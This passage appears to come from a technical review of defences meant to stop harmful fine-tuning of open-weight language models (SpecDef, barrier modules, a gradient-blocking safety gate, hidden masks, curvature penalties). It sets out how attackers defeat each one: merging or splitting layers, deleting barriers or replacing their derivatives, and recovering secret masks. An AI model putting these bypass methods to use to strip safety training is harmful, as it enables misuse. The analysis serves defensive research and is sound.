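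| Learning rate | α = 10,000 | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 68.6 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| 0.0001 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| 0.00001 | 32.9 | 40.4 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| 0.000001 | −7.5 | 33.9 | 50.4 | 77.2 |
| 0.0000001 | −9.0 | −2.0 | 38.6 | 77.2 |

The repeated 77.2 most likely comes from models so badly damaged that they produced only black images. The protection disappears towards the bottom left. With α = 10,000, a learning rate of 0.000001 recovered the style as well as on the unlocked model. With α = 100,000, the learning rate had to be ten times lower. The defender can raise α further, until rounding spoils the published model, but the attacker can then lower the learning rate again, storing the weights in higher precision if the updates would otherwise round to zero.

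A second test used a version of the same model that had lost the ability to draw nudity. After LoRA training, a detector found an average of 311 instances of nudity in images from the unlocked model and none in images from a model with all 48 matrices locked at α = 10,000. The detector would also find nothing in a black image, so a count of zero doesn't show whether training left the model safe or broken. Locking one randomly chosen matrix at the same α gave no protection, with 313 instances detected.

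### Optimisers that estimate curvature

An optimiser that measures curvature might be expected to take shorter steps along the stretched directions. Rosati and colleagues tried three optimisers on the Llama relearning task. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature along each weight separately and take shorter steps where it is high. Muon handles a whole matrix at once. It takes the running average of the gradients, keeps its singular directions and sets all its singular values to 1.

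Sophia diverged in every run at α = 1,000. AdaHessian did slightly better, with some runs at its lowest learning rate not diverging, but it always diverged at α = 10,000. Muon benefited from the lock at α = 1,000. At its highest learning rate, it reached 62 per cent accuracy after 140 steps, compared with 316 steps on the unlocked model. It partly withstood the lock at α = 10,000 but diverged in every run at α = 100,000.

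In a network with layers eight units wide, trained to separate two intertwined spirals of points, most of the new curvature lay off the Hessian's diagonal, in the interactions between different weights. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate only the diagonal, so they miss this curvature.

This small experiment is also the best evidence that retuning the learning rate alone may not defeat SpecDef. The search covered rates down to a billionth, and the lock reduced Adam's best rate from 0.01 to 0.0000001. Even at that rate, Adam classified only 65 per cent of the points correctly after 1,000 epochs, compared with 81 per cent before the lock and 50 per cent for guessing. KFAC, which approximates the curvature layer by layer, fell from 84 to 62 per cent.

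The same experiment included Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the full Hessian and reached about 62 per cent accuracy both before and after the lock. Rosati and colleagues argue that SpecDef slows even exact Newton steps, because the known guarantee for them gets worse when the Hessian changes quickly from place to place. They concede in an appendix that larger weights allow the Hessian to change faster but do not force it to. Moreover, Newton's method is unaffected by any invertible linear change of coordinates, and once the extra layer is in place, changing α is such a change. In exact arithmetic, with an invertible Hessian, Newton's method would therefore follow the same path at every α. The version in the test lacked this property because it added a constant to the Hessian before inverting it, a common safeguard called damping.

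### Multiplying the two layers together

An attacker who looks at the architecture can avoid all of this. The locked model contains pairs of linear layers with nothing between them, and multiplying S by θ′ gives back θ. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef is insecure because an adversary can combine the layers, and that they made no attempt to hide them.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the multiplication takes about 140 billion operations. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on one token takes roughly 48 billion, so undoing five such locks takes about as much computation as training on 14 tokens. The attacker doesn't need to know α, which singular values the defender stretched, or even that the extra layers are a lock. The resulting model is smaller than the one they downloaded, and κ is practically 1 against this attack.

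### Splitting a lock that is better hidden

A defender might find a way to disguise the compensation so that an attacker can't simply multiply it away. Theorem 8 is meant for such cases. It shows how the attacker can shrink large singular values without locating the compensation.

Let M be the largest singular value in any of the network's n weight matrices. The attacker splits each matrix θ = UΣVᵀ into k linear layers:

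θ = (UΣ^(1/k)) · Σ^(1/k) · … · (Σ^(1/k)Vᵀ)

The product is unchanged, so the model's outputs are too, but no singular value now exceeds M^(1/k) (assuming M is at least 1). This adds at most (k − 1)n layers. An equal split is the best possible because the largest singular values of the k factors must multiply to at least M, so at least one of them must be M^(1/k) or larger.

For M = 1,000,000 and k = 3, each large matrix becomes three matrices, each with a largest singular value of 100, since 100 × 100 × 100 is a million. With two layers, that value would be 1,000, and with six it would be 10. Singular values below 1 also move towards 1, with 0.001 becoming 0.1 when k = 3, so the range of scales in training is narrower.

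The theorem limits each factor separately, not their product. In the example, an update to one of the three layers still acts through the other two, which together can stretch a vector 10,000-fold. Only an experiment can show whether the model then trains normally.

Rosati and colleagues tried it on Llama, again on the relearning task, with a single locked layer and a fixed learning rate of 0.00003.

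| Layers added | Unlocked | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 steps | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| 1 | 80 steps | 130 steps | diverged | diverged |
| 2 | 30 steps | 80 steps | 100 steps | diverged |
| 3 | 80 steps | 30 steps | 30 steps | 30 steps |

The runs that didn't diverge all reached about 60 per cent accuracy. The threshold is consistent when α is expressed as a stretch per layer. Training still worked at a stretch of 316 (α of 100,000 over two layers) but not at 1,000 (a million over two layers, or a billion over three). If the threshold is around 300, the defender has to make α about 300 times larger to offset each layer the attacker adds.

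Locking the whole network makes the attack more expensive. Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chat model whose refusals normally disappear within 10 steps of harmful fine-tuning. SpecDef itself enlarged it from 360 to 876 million parameters. To train it again at a learning rate of 0.0000001, the attacker had to enlarge the locked model further:

| α | Size needed, relative to the locked model |
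|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1 million | about 6 times |
| 10 million | about 10 times |

These factors are higher than expected from the Llama results. One locked layer can keep a moderate stretch without disrupting the rest of the network, but moderate stretches in many layers multiply and make the activations and gradients too large.

Rosati and colleagues report that the strongest lock raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the parameter count to 4.99 billion. Both are about 5.7 times their starting values, so they fit the sixfold case better than the tenfold one. The time per step rose by a factor of only 2.8, from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

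An attacker wouldn't need these resources against SpecDef as published, since multiplying the pairs together takes far fewer. The figures estimate what attacking a well-hidden version might require. They don't set a minimum, because the theorem shows that a certain number of layers is enough but doesn't rule out a less demanding attack. The attacker also needs the extra resources only during training, and can then multiply the added layers back together and share a model the same size as the one they started with.

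### What Theorem 7 rules out

Rosati and colleagues argue that this problem extends beyond SpecDef by proving that only the weight matrices can make the curvature arbitrarily large. Theorem 7 covers networks that alternate weight matrices with activations applied to each number separately, assuming that the inputs have bounded size and that the activations and their first two derivatives are roughly non-expansive, meaning they don't amplify differences much. Then the data and activations contribute at most a fixed factor to the curvature, and the rest must come from the weights, where the attacker can split it up. They expect the result to extend to attention and normalisation, with similar bounds on those parts.

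From this, the paper concludes that any defence that works by delaying convergence on harmful tasks is vulnerable to the splitting attack. The theorem supports a narrower claim because it concerns unbounded curvature. A lock may need only a large finite amount, some of which could come from other parts of the network. A defender who can change the architecture could also add an activation steep enough to break the theorem's assumptions, though the paper regards such activations as exotic.

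Rosati and colleagues found that the weights of earlier defences had singular values close to those of the unprotected model. Those defences seem to work by aligning the training signal with directions in which the loss is unusually flat, and they say explicitly that their framework doesn't rule such methods out. The theorem also doesn't cover a lock that makes each step take more computation without changing the number of steps.

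### Accidents and adversaries

Given these attacks, Rosati and colleagues defend SpecDef only for the safety regime, where nobody is trying to break the lock by reading the architecture and multiplying matrices. A company may fine-tune a chat model on harmless customer data and weaken its refusals without noticing, or a model may learn unsafe behaviour because its training accidentally rewards it. A lock that makes an ordinary training run fail within ten steps would at least make the damage noticeable, and a developer could cite it as evidence of taking care.

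In the security regime, they claim much less. A lock that multiplies the training budget might deter people with little skill or money, but not a state that wants help with a weapons programme. For real guarantees, they suggest other approaches, such as hardware that verifies what it runs or encryption that lets people use a model without seeing its weights.

The line between the regimes is somewhat blurry, because attackers no longer need skill once somebody publishes a script. Still, weak locks may have a legal use. The 2025 workshop paper by Rosati and colleagues extends the comparison with digital rights management to anti-circumvention law, which forbids bypassing such protections. If such laws covered model weights, even a lock that is easy to remove could have some legal force.

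SpecDef is also poorly suited to preventing accidents. It blocks all fine-tuning, so the company with the customer data can't do its legitimate work, and its engineers have good reason to look for a way around the defense. If a developer sets α too low, a careless user could strip out the refusals sooner than without SpecDef, as in some of the GPT-OSS runs.

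## Barrier modules and hidden masks

An attacker can undo SpecDef because its compensating layer sits next to the matrix it corrects. A barrier module spoils gradients while leaving the outputs nearly unchanged. It can be just as exposed, so the defender has to stop the attacker from removing or bypassing it.

### How one module affects every earlier layer

Suppose a layer turns a vector h into f(h), and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to f(h). The gradient with respect to h is then Jᵀg, where J is the layer's Jacobian. In a model with n layers and a barrier B after layer k, the signal that reaches layer k is

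J_Bᵀ · J_{k+1}ᵀ · … · J_nᵀ · g

where g is now the gradient at the model's output. All the layers up to k learn from this product, so one bad factor spoils the signal for all of them. Layers after the barrier still get their usual gradients, which is a reason to put the barrier near the end.

If J_B multiplies the gradients by 0.001, they vanish, and if it multiplies them by 1,000, they explode. Adam largely cancels either effect when the factor is constant, as it does with uniform rescaling. But it can't correct a gradient that is exactly zero or has the wrong sign half the time.

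The barrier also has to lie on the transformer's main path. Each attention or feed-forward block adds its result to its own input, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the inner computation. If a defender flattened only the inner computation, the gradient would still pass through the identity term.

### A barrier made from a sine wave

A toy barrier for a single number is

B(h) = h + 0.001·sin(h/0.00001)

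Its output never differs from h by more than 0.001, but its derivative is

B′(h) = 1 + 100·cos(h/0.00001)

which swings between −99 and 101. A full swing takes a change in h of only about 0.00006, and the derivative is negative almost half the time.

Suppose a model has one weight, w = 1, and outputs that weight. The target is 1.1, the loss is the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. Without the barrier, the gradient is −0.2 and the first step moves w to 1.02. With the barrier, the output B(w) is 1.00004, almost unchanged, but B's derivative at w = 1 happens to be −98.9. The gradient becomes 19.8 and the first step moves w to −0.98, which is about a hundred times as far as without the barrier and in the wrong direction.

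A lower learning rate shortens the step but doesn't correct its direction. If the rate is low enough for w to follow the wave itself, training stops at the nearest crest, where the derivative is zero and the output is only about 1.001.

The derivative still averages 1 over each swing, so the correct signal remains, but the noise around that average has a standard deviation of about 71. If the noise were independent from token to token, averaging over 5,000 tokens would reduce it to the size of the signal, and averaging over 500,000 would reduce it to a tenth of the signal.

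Any barrier that stays within 0.001 of its input has this weakness. Its average slope between h − 0.1 and h + 0.1 must be within 0.01 of 1. The derivative can therefore be wrong only on a small scale, either by swinging back and forth or by staying at zero between sudden jumps. Rounding h to the nearest 0.001 produces such jumps. It changes h by at most 0.0005 but makes the gradient zero almost everywhere.

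### Deleting the barrier or replacing its derivative

An attacker who recognises the toy barrier can delete it, which changes the output by at most 0.001. The attacker can instead keep B in the forward pass and treat its derivative as 1 in the backward pass. The gradient is then −0.2 again, and w moves to 1.02 as before. Both attacks take almost no compute, so κ is about 1.

Recognising such a module isn't hard either. The attacker can pass ordinary inputs through it and see that they come out nearly unchanged, then compare its derivative with how much the output changes when the input moves a larger distance.

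Research on adversarial examples had the same problem in 2018. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers find the change by following the gradient with respect to the input while the classifier's weights stay fixed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making this gradient useless, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

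The paper distinguishes three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step without a useful derivative. Stochastic gradients vary because the defence makes random choices, so the attacker averages over many of them. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation. The attacker avoids these chains by rewriting the problem in other variables.

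Athalye and colleagues get around shattered gradients by running the real network on the forward pass and replacing the layer that shatters them with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. If that layer's output is close to its input, the identity function works. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often takes more steps.

They found that using the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes often worked far worse or not at all, because the altered image still had to fool the real classifier. Someone fine-tuning an open-weight model doesn't have this problem, because they own their copy and can keep running it without the barrier. Rosati and colleagues cite the 2018 work when they dismiss high-variance gradients as a way to resist fine-tuning.

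Testing only with standard attacks can miss the weakness. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as random search succeeding where gradient-based attacks fail. Other researchers then treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the signs don't cover every case. Similarly, a failed fine-tuning run is weak evidence that a barrier works if nobody has tried to remove the barrier.

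### Why a hidden barrier is hard to build

Sakamoto and colleagues conclude that a barrier has to be inseparable from the model and that the defender has to train it rather than write it by hand. The defender could replace a whole module with a trained imitation that has a bad Jacobian, but imitation training tends to produce smooth functions. DLR-Lock also replaces modules with trained imitations, but for a different purpose.

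With the toy barrier, for example, a network that learned plain h instead of B(h) would have a mean squared error of only 0.0000005, so training on outputs would do little to make it learn the wave. A defender could add a reward for bad derivatives, but would then face the difficulties of searching for bad curvature.

A wider wave would be easier to learn, but it would damage the outputs more. The slopes of about ±100 come from dividing the wave's height, 0.001, by its width, 0.00001. A wave 1,000 times wider would also have to be 1,000 times taller to keep the same slopes, and would then shift the output by up to 1.

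The defender might train later layers to undo this distortion. If a smooth correction undoes it exactly, the barrier and the correction together form the identity, whose Jacobian is also the identity, so layers before the pair receive their ordinary gradients again.

Sakamoto and colleagues argue for this conflict but don't measure how much quality a barrier of a given strength would cost.

### The Unidirectional Safety Gate

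*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a barrier meant to block only harmful training examples. The barrier, called the Unidirectional Safety Gate, sits after the last transformer block and consists of a "cubic layer" and an "Inverse Adapter", which restores the model's normal outputs.

To build the cubic layer, the defender runs a set of harmful questions and answers through the model and collects the hidden states, the vectors that leave the last block. The defender then looks for directions at right angles to all of them. If the columns of V are unit vectors that span these directions, and W = VVᵀ, then hW = 0 for every hidden state h in the set, with h written as a row. The layer computes

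O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h

The bracket is a single number, so the layer stretches or shrinks h without turning it. If g is the gradient arriving at the layer's output, the layer passes back

2(g·h)hW + (hWhᵀ)g

Both terms contain hW, so both are zero for the harmful examples in the set.

In two dimensions, suppose the harmful states all lie along the first axis, so that W = diag(0, 1). For the harmless state (3, 4), the bracket is 16 and the output is (48, 64). The Inverse Adapter takes this output y and computes

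y·(yWyᵀ)^(−1/3)

Here yWyᵀ is 64², or 4,096. Its cube root is 16, and dividing y by 16 gives back (3, 4). But the cubic layer maps the harmful state (5, 0) to (0, 0), and no adapter can recover the original state from that output.

Huang and colleagues avoid this by using directions in which the harmful states are very small but not zero. The inverse can then recover a state such as (5, 0.01). But an exact inverse also cancels the cubic layer's effect on the gradient, apart from rounding error, just as an exact correction would for the wider wave.

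What actually blocks training in the practical version is an explicit rule in the backward pass. It measures

r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

and sets the gradient to zero if r(h) is at or below a threshold. For (5, 0.01) this ratio is 0.002, and for (3, 4) it is 0.8. In the experiments, the thresholds ranged from 0.00044 to 0.0046.

### Tests with the gate in place

Huang and colleagues tested the gate on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with three collections of harmful requests. They trained only the last five transformer blocks. The table's attack success rates are the percentages of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully. The last column gives the percentage of safe examples whose gradients could still pass through the gate.

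| Model and dataset | Before training | After, no gate | After, with gate | Safe examples passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, JailbreakBench | 4 | 55 | 4 | 100 |
| Qwen, HarmfulBench | 5 | 29 | 5 | 100 |
| Qwen, BeaverTails | 7 | 21.5 | 7 | 79 |
| Llama, JailbreakBench | 1 | 74 | 1 | 100 |
| Llama, HarmfulBench | 4 | 37 | 4 | 100 |
| Llama, BeaverTails | 3.5 | 78 | 3.5 | 69 |

The unchanged success rates follow almost directly from the set-up. For the first two datasets, the attack used the same 100 examples the defender had used to build the gate. For BeaverTails, the defender's reference set also covered the attacker's data. In each case, the defender set the threshold high enough to block every reference example. If every training example's gradient is set to zero, the five blocks receive no training signal.

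Harmful examples that were not used to build the gate are harder to cover. In the Qwen test on BeaverTails, such examples still tended to have lower ratios than safe ones, so the gate can catch some of them. But Huang and colleagues warn that changing the input format can make the method ineffective.

Adding more harmful examples to the construction soon leaves no direction at right angles to all their hidden states. The exact method ran out of such directions after 13 to 91 examples, depending on the model and dataset. The approximate method handled more. With 500 BeaverTails examples on Qwen and a threshold that blocked 95 per cent of them, it still let through just over 60 per cent of safe examples.

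### If the attacker can change every part

All these tests assume a "partially protected" release, in which most weights are open but the developer keeps the gate in place, for example by encrypting it or merging it with other computations. Huang and colleagues exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, saying that this would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning.

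That isn't true of the gate as built. An attacker who can change every part of the model can delete both the cubic layer and the adapter. Because the two cancel each other, this leaves the original model, with practically the same outputs. In a check on 500 harmless examples, the adapter's restored states led to the same top prediction as the original model every time. The attacker could also keep both parts and remove the blocking rule, which is part of the training program, not the weights. Either way, κ is about 1.

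Huang and colleagues suggest a possible protection, which is to train one new block to replace both the adapter and the transformer block after it. They call this a preliminary feasibility check. This approach also requires a different placement from the main tests, where no transformer block follows the gate.

An attacker may not need to touch the protected part. Huang and colleagues fixed the threshold on Qwen and continued training on harmless data unlike the data used to set it. The gate still blocked all the harmful reference examples at a learning rate of 0.00001, but at 0.0003 it blocked none, because training had moved the model's hidden states. An attacker could therefore train on harmless data first and harmful data second, though Huang and colleagues didn't test that sequence or report how useful the model remained.

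### Hiding which weights learned

A defender who can't hide a module might hide something about the weights instead. Wang and colleagues' Private Mask Pre-Training does this from the start of pretraining, so a developer can't apply it to a finished model.

The developer first trains for a warm-up of up to 500 steps. At each step, the program ranks all the weights by the size of their gradients and selects the top 70 per cent. When successive selections overlap by at least 99 per cent for five steps, the developer fixes the selection as the mask. Such a selection is called an "early-bird lottery ticket", a name taken from earlier research on small subnetworks that learn nearly as well as the whole network.

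During the rest of pretraining, only the selected weights change:

θ_M ← θ_M − η∇L(θ_M + θ_F)

θ_F ← θ_F

Here θ_M holds the selected weights and θ_F holds the other 30 per cent, which stay at their random starting values. The network uses both sets to compute its outputs. The developer then publishes all the weights but not the mask.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, including those that pretraining kept frozen. Wang and colleagues argue that this damages what the model has learned, because pretraining found a good setting of the trained weights θ_M for one particular setting of the frozen weights θ_F. They assume that the loss curves upwards much more steeply along the frozen weights than along the trained ones. In support, they plot the loss of a masked model along two random directions. The loss stays low when only the trained weights change but rises sharply when all the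 weights do.

They also make a stronger theoretical claim, that one sufficiently small step of ordinary fine-tuning raises the expected pretraining loss by at least cη² for some positive constant c. The stated assumptions don't imply this. A counterexample is the loss ½(y − 1)², where y is a frozen weight that starts at 0. The curvature is positive and the loss is flat along all other weights, as the argument requires. But one gradient step with η = 0.1 moves y to 0.1 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405.

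According to the proof sketch, the first-order term of the change in loss has no guaranteed sign, and for small steps that term usually decides whether the loss rises or falls. Weights that pretraining never adjusted may have room for improvement. The result also concerns the pretraining loss, which can rise in any model while the model gets better at a new task.

### Results and objections

Wang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and a 1.1-billion-parameter model with the TinyLlama architecture. They pretrained each with and without a mask, then fine-tuned them on GLUE, a collection of short language-understanding tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The table gives simple averages of the nine reported scores, in per cent.

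| Model | Fine-tuning | Ordinary pretraining | Hidden mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| GPT-2 | LoRA | 54.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-2 | All weights | 51.2 | 44.2 |
| TinyLlama | None | 38.4 | 42.2 |
| TinyLlama | LoRA | 66.4 | 58.8 |
| TinyLlama | All weights | 68.6 | 59.6 |

The mask made fine-tuning less effective but didn't prevent it. On QNLI, a task with two possible answers, full fine-tuning raised the masked TinyLlama's accuracy from 50.7 to 63.8 per cent, and the unmasked model's from 50.6 to 79.4 per cent. Trying three learning rates and training for more epochs didn't close the gap. These figures don't give a value for κ, because they compare accuracy after similar training rather than the compute needed to reach the same accuracy.

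Sakamoto and colleagues object most strongly to the scores before fine-tuning. On the film-review task, all four models scored between 50 and 51 per cent, which is what guessing would give. These scores can't show that the mask preserves quality, since a damaged model would also score about 50 per cent. Comparing perplexity on ordinary text would be much more informative.

This also makes the results after fine-tuning hard to interpret. A model that learned less in pretraining usually fine-tunes worse, with or without a lock. Because the mask leaves 30 per cent of the weights unable to learn, some of the gap may reflect a weaker model. Even users with the mask recovered only part of the lost performance, which suggests that hiding the mask doesn't explain the whole gap. But a random mask of the same size generally left the model easier to fine-tune, so the number of frozen weights can't fully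 explain it either.

The update rule that Wang and colleagues give shows that the masked weights do contribute to the forward computation, but only as fixed random numbers. Sakamoto and colleagues describe the loss of capacity somewhat differently, saying that these weights don't contribute to the computation.

The experiments were also small. Pretraining used about 164 million tokens (20,000 updates on 32 sequences of 256 tokens each). For TinyLlama, that is roughly one token for every seven parameters, whereas developers normally train language models on many tokens per parameter. The effect might grow or disappear in a fully trained model.

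The secrecy of the mask is doubtful too. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient sizes of selected and frozen weights overlap, and conclude that an attacker can't separate the two groups. But they assume the attacker doesn't know what fraction of weights the developer selected or how masking affects the distribution of gradients. An attacker who knows the method could learn both by training similar models. Their plot also leaves out the gradients an attacker would look at first, those close to zero, which they say belong mostly to frozen weights.

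An attacker could measure gradients over many batches and freeze the weights whose gradients stay smallest. The attacker would only need to recover the mask accurately enough to improve fine-tuning. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the sizes of the weights, or the second derivatives of the loss with respect to them, might also reveal the mask.

The weights' starting values could also help reveal which weights are frozen. A program generates these values from a number called the random seed, and frozen weights keep them exactly. Wang and colleagues publish their seed, 42. Anyone who can reproduce the starting values from the seed can find the frozen weights by checking which released weights haven't changed. A developer would therefore have to keep the seed secret along with the mask.

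## Penalties that search for bad curvature

A penalty lock needs neither an extra module nor a secret mask. The defender searches for weights that raise a penalty Ω, a stand-in for the difficulty of fine-tuning, while keeping the loss within ε of the original:

maximise Ω(θ) subject to L(θ) < L(θ₀) + ε

The defender usually minimises the damage to the model minus λΩ(θ), where λ sets how much damage the defender will accept to make fine-tuning harder.

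### Four stand-ins for difficulty

Ideally, Ω would be the amount of compute the attacker needs, but measuring that means running the attack. Defenders who don't simulate fine-tuning have to use a quantity that takes less compute to calculate.

The simplest penalty uses the distance from the starting weights, ‖θ − θ₀‖². A large distance doesn't necessarily slow training, because reordering a layer's hidden units moves the weights a long way and the model still trains exactly as fast.

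Another choice is the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of all the curvatures. A program can estimate it without building the Hessian H by drawing random vectors z with entries of 1 and −1 and averaging zᵀHz. But the trace ignores how the curvatures are spread. A bowl with a curvature of 1,000 in both of its two directions has a trace of 2,000, yet gradient descent reaches the bottom in one step at the right learning rate. Gradient descent takes far longer on the earlier bowl with curvatures of 20 and 1, which has a trace of only 21.

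The condition number measures only the spread between the largest and smallest curvatures. If the smallest curvature lies along a direction in which the new task requires no movement, it doesn't slow training. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) object in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a large condition number weakens the guarantee of fast training but doesn't guarantee slow training. The same objection applies to the proof for SpecDef.

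The penalty that takes the least compute is the sum of the largest singular values of each weight matrix. Sakamoto and colleagues interpret SpecDef as using this penalty. It needs no data, but it can increase while the curvature falls. If a model normalises its queries, multiplying a query matrix by ten raises that matrix's contribution to the sum tenfold and divides the curvature along that matrix by a hundred.

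### The MNIST experiment

Sakamoto and colleagues tried the distance and the Hessian trace on a two-layer ReLU network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They minimised

MSE(f_θ₀, f_θ) − λΩ(θ)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the outputs of the original and the modified network. Matching outputs is stricter than keeping the loss low. They warn that a defender who preserves only the loss on one task may damage the model's other abilities.

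Each run used stochastic gradient descent with gradient clipping, which limits the length of each step. Each penalty was tested with 29 values of λ and three learning rates, for a total of 87 combinations. A plot of the results shows how far each run changed the outputs and how far it raised Ω. No run reached a high Ω with the original function intact.

They also tried four scopes for the trace: all the weights, the first layer only, a random 10 per cent and a random 50 per cent. In every scope, a larger λ mainly produced larger output errors, even though confining the curvature to some of the weights might have left the others free to preserve the outputs.

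The plots also include rescaled copies of the network with a large distance and a large trace, so suitable weights exist. Sakamoto and colleagues conclude that gradient descent cannot reach these points from the pretrained weights, but they don't explain what prevents it from moving along the curve of rescaled copies.

### What may stop the search

The two-weight model offers a possible answer. Its output is w₂w₁, both weights are 1, and the defender wants to keep the output at 1. The Hessian trace of the squared-error loss is 2(w₁² + w₂²). On the curve of rescaled copies, where the weights are 1/a and a, this becomes 2(a² + 1/a²), which is lowest at a = 1. A balanced model therefore starts where the trace has zero slope along the curve. The trace rises fastest when both weights grow together, which changes the output.

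With λ = 0.05, gradient descent from exactly balanced weights settles with both weights at about 1.05. The trace rises only from 4 to 4.4, and the output is 10 per cent too high.

If the weights start slightly unequal, the search does slide along the curve. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies w₂² − w₁² by about 1.04. Starting from 0.99 and 1.01, the weights reach roughly 0.3 and 3.1 after 140 steps. The trace is then about 20, and the output error has fallen to 2 per cent.

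But it soon becomes unstable. The steepest curvature is now also about 20, the stability limit 2/η for a learning rate of 0.1. The output begins to swing, and swings larger than about 1 shrink the imbalance again.

To continue, the defender has to lower the learning rate as the curvature rises. If the defender keeps the rate at one over the curvature, each step adds about 0.4 to the curvature. It then takes about 50,000 steps to reach 20,000, the curvature for the locked pair 0.01 and 100.

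The same limit may have stopped the MNIST runs, especially if each kept its learning rate fixed. Clipping would also have slowed them. If W₂ has norm 10 and no step moves the weights by more than 0.01, multiplying W₂ by 100 takes at least 99,000 steps.

The failure to raise the distance is harder to explain. Some border pixels are blank in every MNIST training image, so the first-layer weights attached to them can change without affecting the outputs on that data. Both terms of the objective have zero gradient at θ₀, so a run needs a small perturbation to start. With a random perturbation and enough steps, it should be able to move those unused weights arbitrarily far. The length or settings of the runs may therefore be partly responsible. Moving unused weights would raise Ω but would not slow down an attacker.

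### Is the search self-defeating?

Sakamoto and colleagues call the penalty approach self-defeating. Their argument has four premises:

1. The defender wants weights from which gradient descent makes slow progress.
2. Known formulas for such weights are reversible, so the defender has to search by gradient descent.
3. Gradient descent cannot reach weights that resist gradient descent.
4. The attacker can compute the same gradients as the defender, and so can lower Ω again.

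The third premise is too strong as a general rule. In the two-weight model, higher curvature slowed the search but didn't stop it. κ also leaves out the defender's costs, and a developer who has paid for pretraining could afford a search that takes a hundred times as long as a typical fine-tuning run.

Repair may still take a lot of computation under the fourth premise. Two people with the same information can face problems of very different difficulty. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product. In the two-weight model, lowering the trace by gradient descent takes about as many steps as raising it did. If that held for a real model, a lock that took a long search to create would also take a long search to undo.

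The attacker still has several advantages. A partial repair may be enough, and it only has to preserve the abilities the attacker wants. There may also be a shortcut. For example, an attacker can rebalance the two weights immediately, even if the defender took 50,000 steps to unbalance them.

Closed-form constructions such as SpecDef avoid this difficult search, but attackers already have shortcuts that easily reverse them. Nobody has proved that combining the two approaches must fail. For example, a defender could rescale the weights first and then continue training from there. The MNIST runs started from the pretrained weights instead. An attacker would probably begin by rebalancing the resulting weights, and only an experiment could show how much of the lock would survive.

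The small network also limits how far the results apply to language models. A large model has many more directions in which its weights can move with little effect on the outputs, which might make bad weights easier to find, but each estimate of its curvature takes more compute. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that if gradient descent fails on these simple penalties, it is unlikely to succeed at raising the true difficulty of fine-tuning. But a penalty that is simple to write down isn't necessarily easier to raise. The experiment is good evidence against this kind of search on a small network, and weaker evidence against penalties in general.

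### Bad conditioning for one task only

Searches with a narrower aim have had more success. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) try to worsen the condition number for a harmful task without worsening it for the original one. This is selective resistance rather than a lock, but it shows what a defender can do by using the condition number as Ω.

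Their theory covers a linear model. A square matrix θ, the feature extractor, turns an input x into features xᵀθ. The attacker leaves θ alone and trains only a linear classifier on the features, a method known as linear probing, using gradient descent and squared error. If the rows of X_H are the harmful inputs and K_H = X_HᵀX_H, the Hessian for the attacker's classifier is, up to a constant factor,

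H_H = θᵀK_Hθ

The original task has a matching Hessian, H_P = θᵀK_Pθ. Zheng and colleagues call a model immunised if it meets three conditions:

- cond(H_H) is much larger than cond(K_H), the value for someone who trains directly on the raw inputs.
- cond(H_P) is no larger than cond(K_P).
- The model still performs about as well on the original task.

Suppose K_P = diag(100, 1) and K_H = diag(1, 100), so the two datasets vary most along different axes. The extractor θ = diag(0.1, 1) gives H_P = diag(1, 1) and H_H = diag(0.01, 100). The original task's condition number falls from 100 to 1, while the harmful task's rises from 100 to 10,000.

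Zheng and colleagues relate the strength of immunisation to the angles between the main directions of the two datasets, and say that perfect alignment rules it out. (Their formula for the Hessian's singular values is not valid for every θ, but the training guarantees below don't rely on it.) The algebra gives a more precise limit when θ and K_P are invertible:

cond(H_H) / cond(H_P) ≤ cond(K_P^(−1/2) K_H K_P^(−1/2))

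The limit on the right-hand side depends only on the data. In the example it is 10,000, which the extractor achieves. If K_H were diag(10, 1), the main directions would align, but the limit would still allow a tenfold gap. If the harmful data varied in the same way as the original data, the limit would be 1, and no extractor could treat the two tasks differently.

To find θ, the defender adds two terms to the ordinary training loss. For a Hessian of full rank, with singular values σᵢ, they are

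R_well = ½(σ_max² − average of σᵢ²)

R_ill = 2 / (average of σᵢ² − σ_min²)

The defender applies R_well to H_P to bring its largest singular value down towards the rest, and R_ill to H_H to pull its smallest singular value away from the rest. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on R_well alone lowers cond(H_P), and that a small enough step on R_ill alone raises cond(H_H), provided the targeted singular value is unique. They concede that these guarantees may not hold when the defender combines both steps with ordinary training.

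### Results on linear and deep models

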